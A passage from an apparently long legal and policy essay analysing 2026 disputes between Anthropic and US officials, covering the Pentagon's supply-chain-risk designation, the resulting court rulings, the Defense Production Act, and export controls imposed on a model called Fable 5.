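The hospital doesn't have to show that anyone lied. If it had the promise written into its contract, it only has to show that the developer broke the promise and what that cost the hospital. If it only read the promise online, it needs evidence that it relied on it, such as an email in which its managers chose this supplier because of the outside testing. If the system works well, the hospital can't recover the whole $300,000. Its loss might be closer to what it would pay to test the model.

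Of these, only the attorney general could plausibly stop the release in advance, and only if someone warns the office before June.

Different wording would help some potential plaintiffs and hurt others. If the developer had written "Outside experts test every model before we release it", investors could more easily argue that the statement was false in March, provided the developer was already releasing untested models then. But the hospital would have a weaker claim that the developer had promised anything about the next model.

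## What may a government do when a developer refuses?

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

Much of this went beyond choosing another supplier. Anthropic challenged it in two federal courts, and won in one and lost in the other.

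### The limits Anthropic would not drop

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the military was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always contained the two limits. These were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

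At first the Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

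Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The Pentagon could test the reliability claim, but the surveillance argument is about what the law ought to forbid, and it is harder for a supplier to insist on its own view of that against an elected government. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

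In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for limits on use in a long essay and a newspaper interview. When they met on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

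Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump posted his order to the agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

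### What the California court decided

The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin heard the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's orders and to the designation made under a 2010 defence procurement law. She temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26. On August 27 she granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is allowed when the important facts aren't in dispute.

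| Anthropic's claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech, under the First Amendment | Won | Officials punished the company for criticising them publicly |
| Lack of due process, under the Fifth Amendment | Won | Officials gave no notice or chance to respond first |
| Unlawful decisions by Hegseth, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Won | He exceeded the statute, skipped required steps and gave implausible reasons |
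| Unlawful orders by agencies, under the same act | Won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon | They carried out an unconstitutional order |
| The president exceeded his powers | Lost | Anthropic didn't show that he clearly lacked the authority |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could then win only by showing that it would have done the same even without the speech.

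Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared the company.

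On due process, she found that giving Anthropic a chance to respond could have changed the result. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed, with no contrary evidence, that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government then stopped relying on that fear and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

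The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The designation relied on the 2010 law, in which Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth also had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but he only asserted that there were none. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

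Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The company cited the relevant statutes only in passing, so a president who gave such an order for a lawful reason might still win.

Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, and her ruling doesn't stop officials from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic. A developer that keeps a commitment can therefore lose the sale, but under the ruling officials can't also punish it for speaking out.

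### The government's case

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a military that depends on a model has to plan around the supplier's rules and can't always stop to ask permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

He also cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to this use. But officers might still wonder how Anthropic would respond to the next operation. Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over decisions that belong to elected leaders and the military.

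Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review that designation. In April the court refused to suspend it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

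On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The judges also found that the need for speed excused the missing notice and justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. Anthropic had since replied to the evidence, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind.

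Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that the verbs around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", suggest Congress meant deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

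Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about security better. Any software supplier shapes its product and can refuse to allow some uses of it, so the majority's reading would let Hegseth designate almost any of them. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The majority does have one good textual point, that Congress left the word "adversary" out of the 2018 definition. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

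The two courts disagree more directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had hired it anyway. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only once the talks failed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

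The breadth of the government's response is better evidence than its timing of whether it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both. A failed contract could explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its own supply chain, which is the only measure the D.C. Circuit reviewed. It is a much weaker explanation for why housing regulators had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army couldn't buy it.

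The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

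### When does pressure become coercion?

Officials can criticise a company, urge it to change course and praise its rivals, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech, even if they never issue a formal order.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's informal pressure on book distributors was censorship, although the distributors were legally free to ignore it. The commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done.

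In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. To decide whether an official's words are coercive, lower courts consider the official's tone and power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

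By those measures, Hegseth's ultimatum was plainly coercive. The June calls about Fable 5 probably were too, at least once Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Amodei that a letter was coming. But coercion violates the First Amendment only if officials use it against speech. A factory inspector who says "fix this machine or I will close the plant" also makes a threat, but it is proper if the law lets her close the plant.

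*Vullo* would have helped Anthropic much less in June than in the Pentagon case, because officials were asking it to repair or withdraw a product. Anthropic would have had to show either that officials were really punishing its opinions or that offering a model to the public is itself protected speech, a question courts haven't settled. For most requests about a model's safety, then, the threats officials can make depend on the powers they have.

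### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. A company that wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives up to a year in prison. The act also protects a company from damages if obeying makes it break other contracts. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to order ventilators from General Motors. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

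The act is better suited to shortages than to disagreements over terms. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or orders something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since every version of its military policy contained them. The government could have answered that a supplier can't use its own terms to override a wartime law.

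If the Pentagon had won that argument, Anthropic would have needed to do very little, because the limits existed only in the contract. Officials would have had a harder time if Claude had been trained to refuse certain tasks, because they would have been demanding a differently trained model, which Anthropic didn't sell. Forcing a company to retrain a model also raises free speech questions that no court has answered.

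Hegseth threatened to use the act but never did. The threat hurt his case, because Lin cited it as evidence that he didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. If he had issued a valid order, Anthropic could have obeyed it without betraying the public's trust.

### Export controls

Lutnick's June 12 directive relied on export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of American goods, software and technology. An "is informed" letter like Lutnick's takes effect at once, without public notice, and can cover a product that is not on any control list.

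Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's reason, as Reuters reported it, closely matches this. The concern is plausible for a model with Fable 5's hacking abilities, if someone could get past the safeguards.

Anthropic could still have raised at least three objections:

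- **It had exported nothing.** Customers abroad received Fable 5's answers but not the model, which stayed on servers. Commerce guidance from 2009 treats letting customers use computing power online as a service, not an export. The department could have replied that other rules restrict American companies' support for foreign military intelligence.
- **The order was too broad.** Lutnick cited a few countries of concern but required a licence for every country and every foreign national. In the 2018 act, Congress declared a policy of using export controls only to the extent necessary.
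- **Exports were not the real target.** Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the models offline was the goal. A law about exports is a strange basis for taking a product away from Americans.

The third objection seems the strongest, but Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to consider it. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis for much of Anthropic's victory in California. The company would have had to rely on the Constitution, or persuade a judge that Lutnick had clearly exceeded his powers. A due process claim might have had some force, since Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the concern. Officials could have answered that the matter was urgent. That argument would have been more convincing than in February, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5 while the bypass still worked.

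No court ruled on any of this, partly because the dispute ended too soon. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic won a temporary injunction 17 days after filing suit. If it had sued over Fable 5 on Monday, June 15, the same pace would have brought a ruling on July 2, two days after Lutnick withdrew the controls. An emergency order might have come sooner, but obeying and negotiating probably looked like the quicker way to get the model back. Violating the controls would have risked criminal penalties. After the withdrawal, a judge would have had little to decide, even though the controls could return.

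### Can one principle cover both disputes?

Officials wanted Anthropic to be less restrictive in February and more cautious in June.

| | Pentagon, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Allow all lawful uses | Fix or withdraw the model |
| Anthropic's relevant commitment | A policy that named the two banned uses | A condition that safeguards reliably prevent misuse |
| Anthropic's response | It refused, then sued | It argued, then obeyed the directive |
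| Could officials get what they wanted elsewhere? | Yes, from other AI vendors | No |

One principle that fits both cases is that a developer should keep a commitment that covers the requested act and, if it has none, owes officials a serious answer. In February, Anthropic's commitment named the disputed uses, so it kept its word by refusing. In June, its nearest commitment didn't specify how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawal, so it owed officials an investigation and reasons. The principle applies whether officials want more caution or less.

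How far a commitment binds a developer needs a limit, because a company can make a bad promise. Suppose a developer promises its customers that no government will ever test its models, and officials then have good evidence that one of the models can help build a biological weapon. The developer shouldn't refuse a test just because it promised to, since its duty not to endanger people matters more than the promise.

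A safety commitment sets a minimum, so a developer can cite it to refuse a request to be less careful, but not a request to be more careful. Anthropic could cite its usage policy in the February dispute, but in the June dispute no commitment required it to keep Fable 5 online, so it had to argue from the facts about the bypass.

The Pentagon might object that Anthropic's limits let the company define what counts as careful. An autonomous weapon could save soldiers' lives, and might make fewer mistakes than a frightened young soldier. Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI, since OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban. These are good reasons to doubt that the limits made anyone safer, but Anthropic could still be right to keep them, since it believed Claude wasn't reliable enough and the Pentagon could buy from another company.

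Officials were less consistent about commitments than Anthropic was. Hegseth held that the law should be the only limit on how the military uses a model. David Sacks held that, in June, Anthropic's emphasis on safety obliged it to do more than the law required. These positions are consistent only if the government decides when a company's safety standards count. Anthropic's position has a similar weakness, because in both disputes it wanted its own judgment of its model to prevail, though in February it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

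Officials had no such alternative in June, since only Anthropic could fix or withdraw Fable 5. If the bypass was as dangerous as they believed, they had a much better reason for compulsion than the Pentagon had. They used export controls, but they needed a law written for this kind of compulsion that required them to show their evidence and provided for a quick hearing.
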